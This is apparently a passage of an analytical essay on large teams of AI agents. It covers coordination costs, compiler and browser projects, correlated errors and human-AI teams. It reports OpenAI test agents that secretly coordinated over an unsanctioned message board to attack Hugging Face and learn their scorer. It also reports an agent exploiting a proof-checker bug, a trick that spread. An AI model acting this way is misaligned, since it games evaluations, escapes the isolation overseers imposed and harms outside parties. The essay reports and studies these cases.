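Wu and colleagues call eight agents the empirical optimum, but tokens per agent is a strange thing to minimise, because an agent that does almost nothing uses very few tokens. Total tokens, which the operator pays for, rose with every increase in team size, and adding agents became increasingly expensive past a certain point. This part of the study didn't measure whether larger teams built better software, so it doesn't show what the extra agents are worth.

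For larger jobs, Wu and colleagues recommend an arrangement from Brooks's book, modelled on a surgical team, in which specialists report to a coordinator and rarely talk to each other directly. A team of 32 has 496 possible channels if everyone may talk to everyone, but needs only 31 if one member coordinates the rest.

On five web applications, this arrangement delivered 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an earlier system that also gives agents the roles of a software company. It used four times as many tokens as MetaGPT and took nearly six times as long, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation. The comparison with Claude Code, working as a single agent, is more informative because it used about as many tokens as the team. The team delivered 85.7% of the functions in an average of 215 seconds and the single agent delivered 82.0% in 160 seconds,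 so a well-organised team offers very little on jobs that one agent can finish in three minutes.

Coordination is difficult partly because agents lose information whenever they hand work over. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, calls this a contextual transaction cost, meaning the burden of making what one agent knows usable by another. For example, a planner's summary may leave out the reason for a decision, so the agent that carries it out has to guess. In Liu's simulations, and in some runs with real models, teams modelled on human organisations often did worse than teams that worked from a shared record everyone could inspect. The simulations assume the theory they illustrate, so they are weak evidence on their own. But in two of the largest projects so far, the agents did rely on a shared record, which was the program they were writing.

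The small experiments have a more basic limitation as a guide to large groups. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents equal budgets, which is the right way to isolate the overhead of coordination. But operators usually add agents to use more computing power on a job than one agent can in the time available. They can accept a lot of waste if the job gets done sooner, or gets done at all.

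### Sixteen agents and a compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler from scratch in early 2026. A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. Their compiler can build Linux, one of the largest programs in everyday use, and passes 99% of the tests in most standard test suites.

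No agent was in charge. Each one picked the most obvious next task and claimed it by adding a small text file with the task's name to the shared project. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control software rejected the second claim, and that agent picked another task. When an agent finished, it merged its work with the others' changes and removed the file. The agents often changed the same lines of code, but they could usually resolve the conflicts themselves.

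Running 16 agents in parallel worked as long as there were hundreds of separate tests to fix. When the agents turned to compiling Linux, a single task that either succeeds or fails, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

The agents chose their own tasks, but Carlini got them making progress again by dividing the job into parts they could work on separately. A new test program compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and gave only a random selection to the agents' compiler. If the result didn't run, the fault had to be in the files the agents' compiler had handled. Each agent could then look for a different bug in different files. Carlini also gave some agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation, and says that most of his effort went into the tests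 and the environment around the agents.

The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. Together, that is about 450,000 times as many as Kim and colleagues allowed for an average task. If a line of code averages ten tokens, the finished compiler contains about a million, so the agents wrote 140 tokens for every one they kept. Most of the other output was presumably reasoning, tests and discarded attempts rather than messages between agents. Much of the reading was needed because each session began with an agent that knew nothing about the project.

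The compiler also shows the team's limits. It still relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its output runs more slowly than GCC's even with GCC's optimisations turned off. Towards the end of the project, new features kept breaking old ones. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). He concluded that AI automates the writing of code, which makes design more important. Much of this compiler's design already existed, because people have been writing C compilers for fifty years and have good tests for them.

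### Hundreds of agents and a browser

Cursor, the coding-software company, had much less success with a similar arrangement. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the company first gave all its agents equal status and let them coordinate through a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before claiming a task or updating its status. Agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents completed about as much work as two or three.

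By Amdahl's law, 20 agents that work only 2.5 times as fast as one behave as if 37% of the job had to be done one step at a time. Most of that 37% came from agents waiting for the lock, not from the job itself. Carlini's agents avoided this because an agent whose claim failed took another task instead of waiting.

Cursor then dropped the locks and let agents read the file freely, rejecting a change only if another agent had altered the file in the meantime. That removed the queue, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None of them took responsibility for making the whole project work, and they worked for long periods without making progress.

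The third design was a hierarchy. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and they could appoint further planners for particular areas. Each worker took a task, finished it and handed it in without talking to other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Hundreds of agents organized this way spent close to a week writing a web browser of over a million lines. *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview by Willison (2026), mentions thousands of parallel agents in its subtitle, but Lin describes hundreds working at once.

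The structure had changed, but Cursor told Fortune (2026) that models had also become smarter and could stay coherent for much longer than in earlier experiments of this kind. Lin adds that the wording of the agents' instructions mattered more than the choice of model or the software around it. The company also tried an integrator role to check quality and resolve conflicts, but removed it because it created more delays than it prevented; workers could already resolve conflicts on their own.

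A million lines of code is also a poor measure of success, since a better browser might need fewer. In another project, the agents spent over three weeks moving part of Cursor's product from one programming framework to another. They added 266,000 lines and deleted 193,000. The result passed early automatic checks but still needed careful human review.

Most of this also applies to people working on a large program, who need planners and avoid thankless tasks when nobody is responsible for them. Agents have an advantage when the structure turns out to be wrong because, as Liu points out, an operator can copy, reset and redeploy them with little social disruption. Cursor replaced the whole organisation of its agents at least twice without having to persuade anyone, whereas a company that treated several hundred programmers this way would probably lose many of them.

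### Agent teams in mathematics

In Google's Teamwork framework, agents criticise and revise one another's work for hours or days. Google (2026) announced in August that the framework had solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. For one of them, Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, it produced proofs of more than 40 pages, which the proof-checking program Lean verified.

An earlier Google DeepMind system, the AI Co-Mathematician, organizes its agents in a hierarchy, according to Inbenta's *Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician Tackles Unsolved Problems and Sets New Benchmark Record* (2026). A project coordinator oversees other coordinators, which manage lines of work such as reviewing the literature and searching for counterexamples. Specialist agents do the searching, programming and checking. The system also records failed attempts so that agents don't repeat them.

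People designed the structure in all these projects, and the agents filled in the details. Carlini wrote the rules for claiming tasks, Cursor's engineers split the agents into planners and workers, and Google's engineers built the frameworks for its mathematical teams. Cursor's planners did the most organising themselves, since they set the tasks and decided when to appoint more planners.

A program can also check both the compiler and the proofs easily. Lean can verify a proof however chaotic the team that wrote it, and automated tests can check the compiler. Teams can tolerate wasted effort because bad work gets thrown out before anyone builds on it. Large teams of agents may do much worse at jobs like writing a government's housing policy, where no such check exists and the parts depend on one another in ways that are hard to list in advance.

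These projects also had no human team doing the same job for comparison. Carlini says the compiler cost a fraction of what it would have cost to write it himself, which is surely right. That means agents are cheap and fast, but it doesn't show whether 16 of them coordinate any better than 16 good programmers would.

### Coordination that nobody planned

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI communicated through an unsanctioned message board and coordinated an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had intended each one to work in isolation. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt,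 2026).

noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of the findings, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators found that the agents' motive was to learn how the program that scored the test worked.

This is the best evidence so far that hundreds of agents can work together without a human manager or a structure designed for them. It also fits the idea that copies cooperate easily when they share a goal. All the agents faced the same kind of scoring, so anything one of them learned about it was useful to the rest, and posting a message took almost no effort. Olson's free-rider problem is mild under those conditions. Even so, about 500 of the agents on the board didn't join the attack.

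The incident doesn't show that the same agents could have organised themselves to write a compiler. An attack needs only one attempt to work, so it does little harm if a hundred agents duplicate each other's efforts or follow useless leads. But nearly all of a compiler's parts must work together, and Cursor's equal-status agents got stuck on this kind of work. Unplanned coordination is therefore most likely to succeed at searching, such as for a weakness, a proof or a way around a rule. Large numbers of agents also help most with searching, which matters to anyone who relies on separating agents to keep them under control.

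## Is a group of copies better than a group of different minds?

An operator who needs a thousand agents will usually start a thousand copies of one model. Unlike the members of any human group, the copies have all had the same training and start with the same knowledge. They should have less to argue about than a thousand different minds, but they will also tend to make the same mistakes.

### The case for copies

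Members of a group free ride only if their interests differ from the group's, so free riding should disappear in Bostrom's "copy clan". Sotala thought a designer could build an AI without self-interest, particularly if it had many copies and losing one would hardly threaten their common purpose.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour **superorganisms**, groups of copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He was writing about uploads, human minds that run as software. An upload might accept deletion as long as other copies of it survive. Its employer could then save a copy while the upload was rested and motivated, run it until it tired, delete it, and start again from the saved copy. Workers who objected would presumably lose out to workers who didn't. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary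 pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument to intelligent programs in general and compared the resulting groups to social insects. He thought superorganisms might be more likely to override human values, but might also help to solve global coordination problems.

The argument depends on what the competition rewards. At present, companies decide which models to copy, and they choose the ones customers pay for. They also routinely end instances without needing their consent, so a willingness to be deleted gives a model no advantage yet.

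### Same weights, different aims

Two copies with identical weights behave alike in the same situation, but their situations can differ. If a buyer and a seller both use the same model to negotiate, one copy tries to lower the price and the other tries to raise it. Each copy would take the other side if it were given the other's instructions.

Copies with identical instructions can still be rivals, just as identical twins are when both want to win the same race. If training has taught a model to get the highest score on its own task, each copy pursues its own score. This did not harm cooperation in the attack on Hugging Face, where every agent could use what the others learned about the scoring. But if a company rewarded only the best of ten reports, the ten copies writing them would have a reason to hide their findings from one another.

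Copies also diverge as they work, because each has its own context window. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, note that two exact copies would need the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions, which is rare in practice. Even the language of the instructions can matter. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that cooperation among agents in a group game began at roughly 40 to 60% and then declined, and often collapsed faster with instructions in Vietnamese than in English. An operator can limit this drift by giving copies short tasks, deleting them afterwards and starting every new one from the original, but each copy's experience is then lost unless it leaves notes.

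Agents with a common task can also disagree about how to do it. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference where agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents then pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers, and eventually staged a boycott.

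### Do copies cooperate?

Researchers usually test this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

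Two perfect copies in identical situations would make the same choice, so they would get 2 points each if they cooperate and 1 point each if they defect. This seems a good reason to cooperate. More generally, suppose an agent thinks that the other player will match its choice with probability b and will otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2b points on average and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better if b is above one half.

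Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because an agent's choice is evidence of what its copy will do, but not under causal decision theory, because the choice doesn't cause the copy to do anything.

Kundu and colleagues gave the dilemma to nine models. Without any information about the other player, all except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. The researchers then told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0 to 100%. Six of the nine always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at higher scores. The researchers took only ten samples of each decision, but the pattern across the six models is clear.

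The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoffs and hardly ever the total for both players. Unlike a loyal member of a superorganism, an agent that cooperates for its own benefit will stop when it expects the other player to act differently. Cooperation also became much harder to get in a game with more than two players, which is a serious limitation for groups of thousands. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated for bad reasons, because they responded to the similarity score even when it supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses.

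In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four real copies of a model play together for 20 rounds. In each round, every copy received 10 points and decided how many to put into a common pool, which the software multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each contributed point therefore brought the group 1.6 points but returned only 0.4 to the contributor. The researchers told some groups that they were playing against themselves and others only that they were playing against other AI agents.

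The effect of knowing that the other players were copies varied with the model and its instructions. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 told to seek mutual benefit contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when they knew. Among models told to be selfish, copies of Qwen3 also contributed up to 2.5 points more when they knew, but copies of Llama 4 stopped contributing sooner. When Llama 4 received only the rules, its contributions gradually fell towards zero whether it knew or not.

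Better reasoning doesn't necessarily make models more cooperative. According to Long and Teplica, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models that reason before answering often defected in a similar game, while models that don't mostly cooperated. But Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that more capable models tend to favour evidential decision theory, which should make copies more willing to cooperate. Competition with other groups may also help. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), repeated play and competition between groups sustained cooperation for two of three small models.

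All these games give each player a private payoff, so they test whether copies can overcome a conflict of interest that the researchers created. An operator who owns all the copies can avoid most of the conflict by telling each one to maximise the group's total. Sotala's case for copies is therefore strongest inside one organisation and weakest between organisations that use the same model.

### What a thousand copies are worth

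Even copies that cooperate perfectly may add little to one another's judgement. Suppose n agents estimate the same quantity, the errors all have variance σ², and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the sum of the errors has n terms for the individual agents and n(n − 1) for the pairs, which gives nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the group's average:

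(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The average of m fully independent agents has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the **effective team size**:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

At ρ = 0.3, ten agents are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to only 3.3. A team's effective size never exceeds 1/ρ, however many agents it has.

The same formula applies to people. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of human forecasters typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, so even a very large crowd is worth only about three to ten independent people. The errors of three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 forecasts. Together, the three models were worth 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth 2.1.

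The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so the models' errors would be somewhat correlated even if the models had nothing in common. The human figure comes from earlier research, which may not have used comparable questions.

### The Ringelmann law

In 1913 the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann reported that people pulling together each pull less hard than they do alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, looked for a similar loss in teams of AI agents, where the cause is duplicated answers instead of reduced effort. They allowed the correlation to change with the size of the team by assuming that ρ = c × n^(−β), which gives

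effective team size = n / (1 + c(n − 1)n^(−β)).

The number c measures how similar the agents' answers are, and β measures how quickly that similarity fades as the team grows. If β is 0, the team's effective size can't exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but ever more slowly. It grows in proportion to the team only if β is at least 1. For example, with c = 0.34 and β = 0.25, 30 agents have an effective size of about 6, and 300 have an effective size of about 12.

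Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Each copy answered a question alone and then revised its answer twice. In the debating teams, the copies read one another's answers before revising. In one control, each copy saw only its own earlier answer, and in another, it saw answers to unrelated questions. The researchers also tested debating teams that mixed three different models, Qwen, Llama and Ministral.

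| Questions | Copies that debate | Copies shown unrelated answers | Three different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-choice, academic subjects | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Four-choice, graduate science | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 1.8 | About 6 with 30 agents, still rising | 2.9 |

The figures are the largest effective team sizes the fitted formula allows, except where the table gives a number of agents. When Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted the formula to teams of 2, 3 and 5, it predicted the results for teams of 7 to 30 with an average error of 5 to 12%, depending on the model.

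These numbers measure how varied a team's answers are, which isn't quite the same as how much the team knows. If the answers divide evenly among k options, the score is k, so no team can score above 4 on a four-choice question. Agents that all give the right answer score 1, the same as agents that all give the same wrong one. Five debating Qwen3-8B agents had an effective team size of 1.02, mostly because they agreed on correct answers. The model got 87% of the academic questions right on its own. Variety also isn't always useful, since on the science questions, copies shown irrelevant text gave slightly more varied answers than a mix of three models did.

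On the arithmetic problems, debating raised accuracy by 16 percentage points from a base of about 10%, while copies that only reconsidered their own answers gained 18 points. Reading what the others had written apparently added nothing to the benefit of a second attempt. Debating also used 10 to 45 times as many input tokens per effective agent.

Debate reduces variety because agents tend to adopt the most common answer. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's model, each answer an agent reads removes a constant fraction of the remaining disagreement, so reading four other agents' answers in each of three rounds has the same effect as reading two in each of six. In teams of ten that worked on the arithmetic problems, agreement was nearly the same under both arrangements, between 0.66 and 0.69. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) cites research showing that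 once people can see one another's estimates, their opinions also converge, the group's error rises and its members become overconfident.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Using models from several companies instead of copies of one model reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that pairs of models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information links the two.

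More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. This could be because good models err mostly on trick questions and on questions where the official answer is wrong. But if the pattern also holds for real errors, mixing models will help less as the models improve.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

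The value of diversity therefore depends on how a group chooses among its answers. If a program can check them, as with a mathematical proof, the relevant figure is 98.4%, and every model that sometimes succeeds where the others fail is valuable. If the group has to vote, weaker models can outvote the one with the right answer. A copy of the same model is a poor substitute for a program that checks answers, because it tends to miss the same errors. Kundu and colleagues note that similar models are also vulnerable to similar attacks, so a text that deceives one copy may well deceive them all.

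### What research on human groups adds

In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported that groups of people who did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others, and that this general ability depended only weakly on the members' intelligence. How well the members took turns and read one another's feelings seemed to matter more. Later researchers disputed this and found that individual intelligence explained much of the difference between groups. If Woolley and colleagues are right, copies of an excellent AI system could still make a mediocre team, though what helps people work together may not help AI agents.

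Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 theorem is more directly relevant to copies. They proved that, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen group of problem solvers will do better than a group of the best individual ones. The main condition is that whenever a solution isn't the best possible, at least one available problem solver can improve on it. A large random group will probably include that problem solver, while the best individuals may all get stuck on the same solution.

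Critics such as the mathematician Abigail Thompson have objected that the conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions. In the proof, the "best" group consists of identical copies of the single best problem solver, which unsurprisingly can't help one another. This is a serious weakness in the theorem as an argument about hiring people, since no firm can hire the same person twenty times. But an AI company can run twenty copies of the same model, so the theorem describes its choice fairly well.

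The theorem also assumes that everyone recognises a better solution when someone proposes it. This assumption failed in the Colombian test, where one model nearly always had the right answer but the majority often rejected it. Members of real groups also have trouble understanding one another. Hemmatian and colleagues conclude that diversity improves a group's performance up to a point, after which it mostly adds friction. They report a similar pattern in groups of AI agents with different values, where extreme differences made the group unstable.

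### Making copies differ

The easiest way to vary a group of copies is to give them different instructions, for example by telling one to act as a lawyer and another as an engineer. Genewein and colleagues call this specialisation superficial, and they consider it an open question whether copies with different prompts can achieve what a truly diverse group can. They say AI groups have so far gained mostly from doing more work at once.

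Giving the copies different sources and tools should help more, at least with mistakes that come from missing information. If one copy reads a company's accounts and another interviews its customers, they have different evidence and will often be wrong about different things. But if the model's weights encode a false belief about tax law, both copies have it. Removing such shared errors requires training the copies differently, which is expensive and gradually makes them unable to average their weights or read one another's caches.

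The timing of sharing also matters. Hemmatian and colleagues cite evidence that human groups do better when their members first explore alone and then gradually share more of what they find. An operator can easily arrange this for agents by opening the channels between them later, but it is harder to keep people in an office from talking to each other.

Diversity may also make agents less cooperative. Kundu and colleagues measured how similarly five models answered various sets of questions, then told the models their similarity scores and had them play the prisoner's dilemma. The models mostly cooperated when the scores came from questions about morality or personality, on which they largely agreed. They defected almost every time when the scores came from a very difficult academic exam, on which their answers varied widely. This was a mistake, because two agents can disagree about chemistry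 and still make the same choice in a game. The ideal group would have common goals and varied knowledge, but these models treated a difference in knowledge as a reason not to cooperate. An operator who rewards only the group's total could probably avoid this problem too.

### The abstraction barrier

All current language models learn mainly from what people have written. The **abstraction barrier** is the hypothesis that this confines them to human concepts, able to recombine existing ideas but not to form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues attribute it to Alexander Lerchner, one of their co-authors, who argues that computation can't discover new basic concepts without an experiencing agent to connect symbols to physical reality. If the hypothesis is true, all these models share this limitation, and combining models from different companies would not remove it.

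Genewein and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with a thought experiment about a model trained on as much text as today's models, where the only scientific knowledge in the text is from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could arrive at general relativity without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. That may be so, but no single person could have done it either. People needed centuries and new observations. A fairer test would let many copies of the model run experiments and build on one another's results for the equivalent of centuries.

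Recent mathematics is evidence against the strongest form of the hypothesis. Genewein and colleagues themselves cite FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems that have discovered new mathematical constructions and algorithms by using a language model to search for better programs. They also mention that OpenAI used AI to construct a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that a solution can break down within a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. If such results count as recombining human ideas, then recombination can produce things that human experts had not found, and the barrier is much less limiting than it sounds.

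Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that a new construction in an established field isn't a new basic concept like force, which people had to extract from experience of the physical world. Mathematical results don't test that ability, because a mathematician can work entirely with symbols. But calculus, one of the concepts in the thought experiment, is also mathematics, so the reply supports only part of the original claim.

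Genewein and colleagues suggest that large groups of AI systems might greatly exceed human ability even if the barrier limits each member. This is plausible for problems that people's existing concepts are enough to solve. For other problems, more copies would add very little, and it would make more sense to add members that learn directly from the physical world, such as people, or robots that run their own experiments.

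## Does the advantage remain when people use the same machines?

Most of the advantages described so far belong to whoever runs the AI systems. That may be an organisation of people, since competing companies can all rent AI agents. Several writers therefore argue that a group of AI systems should be compared with a group of people who use AI tools. Others expect the people in such a group to hinder its work.

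### People with tools

In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace argues that "human level" rises as people get better tools. An AI agent that made pictures would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use an image generator. If people keep getting each new ability as a tool, agents may never have an overwhelming lead in the tasks that matter most. Genewein and colleagues faced the same problem in defining superintelligence, so their definition limits the humans to 2010 technology.

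Grace lists some advantages that an agent would keep. Some abilities may not be available as tools. An agent can also take the final goal into account at every step, while a tool handles only its own part of the job. Finally, a built-in ability is quicker to use than a separate tool, just as mental arithmetic is quicker than getting out a calculator. This last advantage matters mainly for short tasks. Spending 30 seconds consulting a tool makes a five-second decision take seven times as long, but hardly affects a decision that takes a month.

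Grace also doubts that a few very clever systems could outdo a whole society, because people get most of their power from knowledge and technology that others have built up. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. An AI system somewhat smarter than a person would add a little to this shared knowledge and technology, and its owner would normally sell the results, so other people could use them. But this argument is about small numbers of systems. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating, and she accepts that a large set of them could make great progress together.

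In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler expects people to have powerful AI services, each doing a limited task such as design or translation, before anyone builds a superintelligent agent with broad goals of its own. If so, the agent would arrive in a world that already had superintelligent advice and security. By Bostrom's definition, an agent has a "superpower" in an area such as hacking or strategy only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. Drexler points out that even an enormous ability is therefore not a superpower if others have it too.

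The advantage then depends on who has the best systems, and when. A developer can use a new model before its customers can, as Anthropic did when an internal version of Claude traced the origin of the cryptographic seeds. Drexler accepts that if private tools made AI research accelerate steeply, the leading group could pull far ahead.

Bach's claim that AGI would make organisations more powerful without changing their nature also looks stronger once the organisation owns the machines. Sotala objected that organisations can't speed up their thinking or copy their members, but a firm that runs agents can do both, at least for the work it gives them.

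In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it, because using tools is part of what makes human intelligence special. They treat chess as an exception, since a person who teams up with a chess program can hardly do better than play the program's moves. They attribute this to speed, which they consider irrelevant in most fields. Where speed matters, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the tasks that must be done quickly, and people control the system as a whole.

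Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. They think most of the remaining error comes from chance. Suppose an event has a 70% probability, and forecasters are scored by the squared difference between their forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A perfect forecaster says 70% and has an average error of 0.21, while someone who says 60% has an average error of only 0.22. But a small edge is worth a lot to anyone who bets on thousands of events, and trained forecasters may not be this close to the true probabilities.

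Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of religions, democracies and corporations. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he told a Harvard audience that AI systems separated from people are not very useful, and are dangerous because they lack the feedback that would keep them stable. Carlini's compiler gives this some support, since his agents got stuck on Linux until he built a better test. After that, though, a program supplied the feedback and the agents continued without him.

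### A firm without people

Dwarkesh Patel takes nearly the opposite view in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines a firm in which AGIs do all the work, including the managing. Google can't hire a second Jeff Dean, one of its most admired engineers, but it could run a million copies of an equally good AI engineer. It could also copy whole teams that worked well together.

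Patel expects copying to change management even more. Copies of "AI Sundar", a digital counterpart of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, review every change to its code and answer every customer. Pichai sees only filtered reports, but a central "mega-Sundar" would absorb what all the copies had seen. The firm could also copy itself, whereas even exceptional companies today can't copy their culture. Patel credits this observation to the writer Gwern Branwen, and it helps to explain why the best companies don't take over every market.

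Ronald Coase's theory of the firm suggests how large an automated company might become. Coase argued that companies exist because using the market has costs, such as those of finding a supplier and agreeing on a contract. Without companies, an employer would have to rehire the staff and rent the office again every day. Organising work inside a company also has costs, which rise as there is more to manage. A company should therefore grow until doing one more activity itself would cost as much as buying it from someone else.

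Suppose that buying any activity on the market adds $100 in such costs, while organising the nth activity inside the firm costs n dollars. The firm will do 100 activities itself. If AI halves the internal costs, the firm will grow to 200 activities. But if AI also halves the cost of using the market, the firm will stay at 100.

Patel expects internal costs to fall more than market costs, because exact copies could exchange their internal states without losing anything. The barriers to sharing between companies also support this, since two firms that use the same model still won't show each other their files. However, AI systems can also find suppliers and check contracts, so Coase's theory alone doesn't imply that firms will grow.

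The central AI is the least convincing part of Patel's picture. If each of 30,000 copies handles 200,000 tokens a day, they produce 6 billion tokens of records. At the reading speed worked out earlier, one instance would need almost three days to read a single day's records, and a million-token context window would hold only 1/6,000 of them. The firm would therefore need a hierarchy of instances to read the records and pass summaries upwards. This hierarchy would be much faster than Google's, but information would still tend to get lost in the summaries. Training the central AI on the records would run into the problems that already prevent copies from learning from one another every hour.

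Patel also says that the copies would have no aim except the firm's profits. That would depend on how the firm trained and rewarded them, because copies rewarded for their own results can become rivals. Even loyal copies of one executive would all tend to make that executive's mistakes.

Patel gives only a 25% chance that his essay roughly describes how firms of AGIs will work. He doesn't think a single firm will inevitably absorb the whole economy, because a very large firm's internal plans can drift away from what customers want, and the firm needs profits and losses to correct them. He also expects conflict between owners and managers to get worse, because the AI managers would know everything about the business while shareholders would still know "roughly nothing".

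A firm with human staff could run the same copies as Patel's firm. Which firm would do better depends on whether the people add more than they cost.

### What experiments on mixed groups found

In *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, Cui and Yasseri (2024) claim that people and AI have complementary abilities and can together outperform either alone. They cite a study in which mixed teams did better than all-human teams. This result shows that AI can help people, but researchers also have to test the AI alone to find out whether people help it.

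*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences in g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination did better than about 74% of unaided people. But combinations scored 0.23 lower than the people alone or the AI system alone, whichever did better.

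Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the team published an update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), with many more results and the same pattern. Combinations beat people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 results. Only 171 of these came with a test of the AI system alone, and there the combinations did worse by 0.35 than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The interval includes the earlier 0.23, so the loss may not have grown. Results differed far more between experiments than chance would explain, so some combinations may well have beaten both.

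The "better of the two" is a demanding standard, because in practice someone has to know beforehand whether to rely on the person or the machine. Still, it is easy to see how a person can make a good system worse. Suppose an AI system is right with probability a, and a person reviews its answers. The person corrects a share c of the wrong answers but spoils a share s of the right ones. The accuracy of the combination is

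a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c,

which is higher than a only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a). If the system is right 90% of the time, the person must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Someone who corrects 30% of the errors and spoils 8% of the right answers lowers the accuracy from 90% to 85.8%. For a system that is right 99% of the time, the required ratio is 99. As AI systems improve, reviewers therefore have to become much more discerning to be of any use.

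There is less evidence on whole teams. *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) mentions a field experiment at Procter & Gamble in which individuals with AI did as well on innovation tasks as teams without it. In another, at the clothing company Gap, some pairs of employees discussed a problem and then had Microsoft's Copilot write it up from the transcript. Their documents scored about 5 points lower on a 22-point scale, and they were much less likely to finish one. But the timing of the sessions and how the documents were graded may explain part of this.

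Sankaran and Banerjee ran a small trial at Microsoft. Twelve AI researchers in three teams had 100 minutes to produce a research paper, using any of four AI tools. All three teams reported that the tools produced material faster than they could take it in. Observers logged 33 exchanges with AI. The teams accepted one result unchanged and modified five, and the observers recorded no decision about the other 27. One team stopped using AI when designing its experiment.

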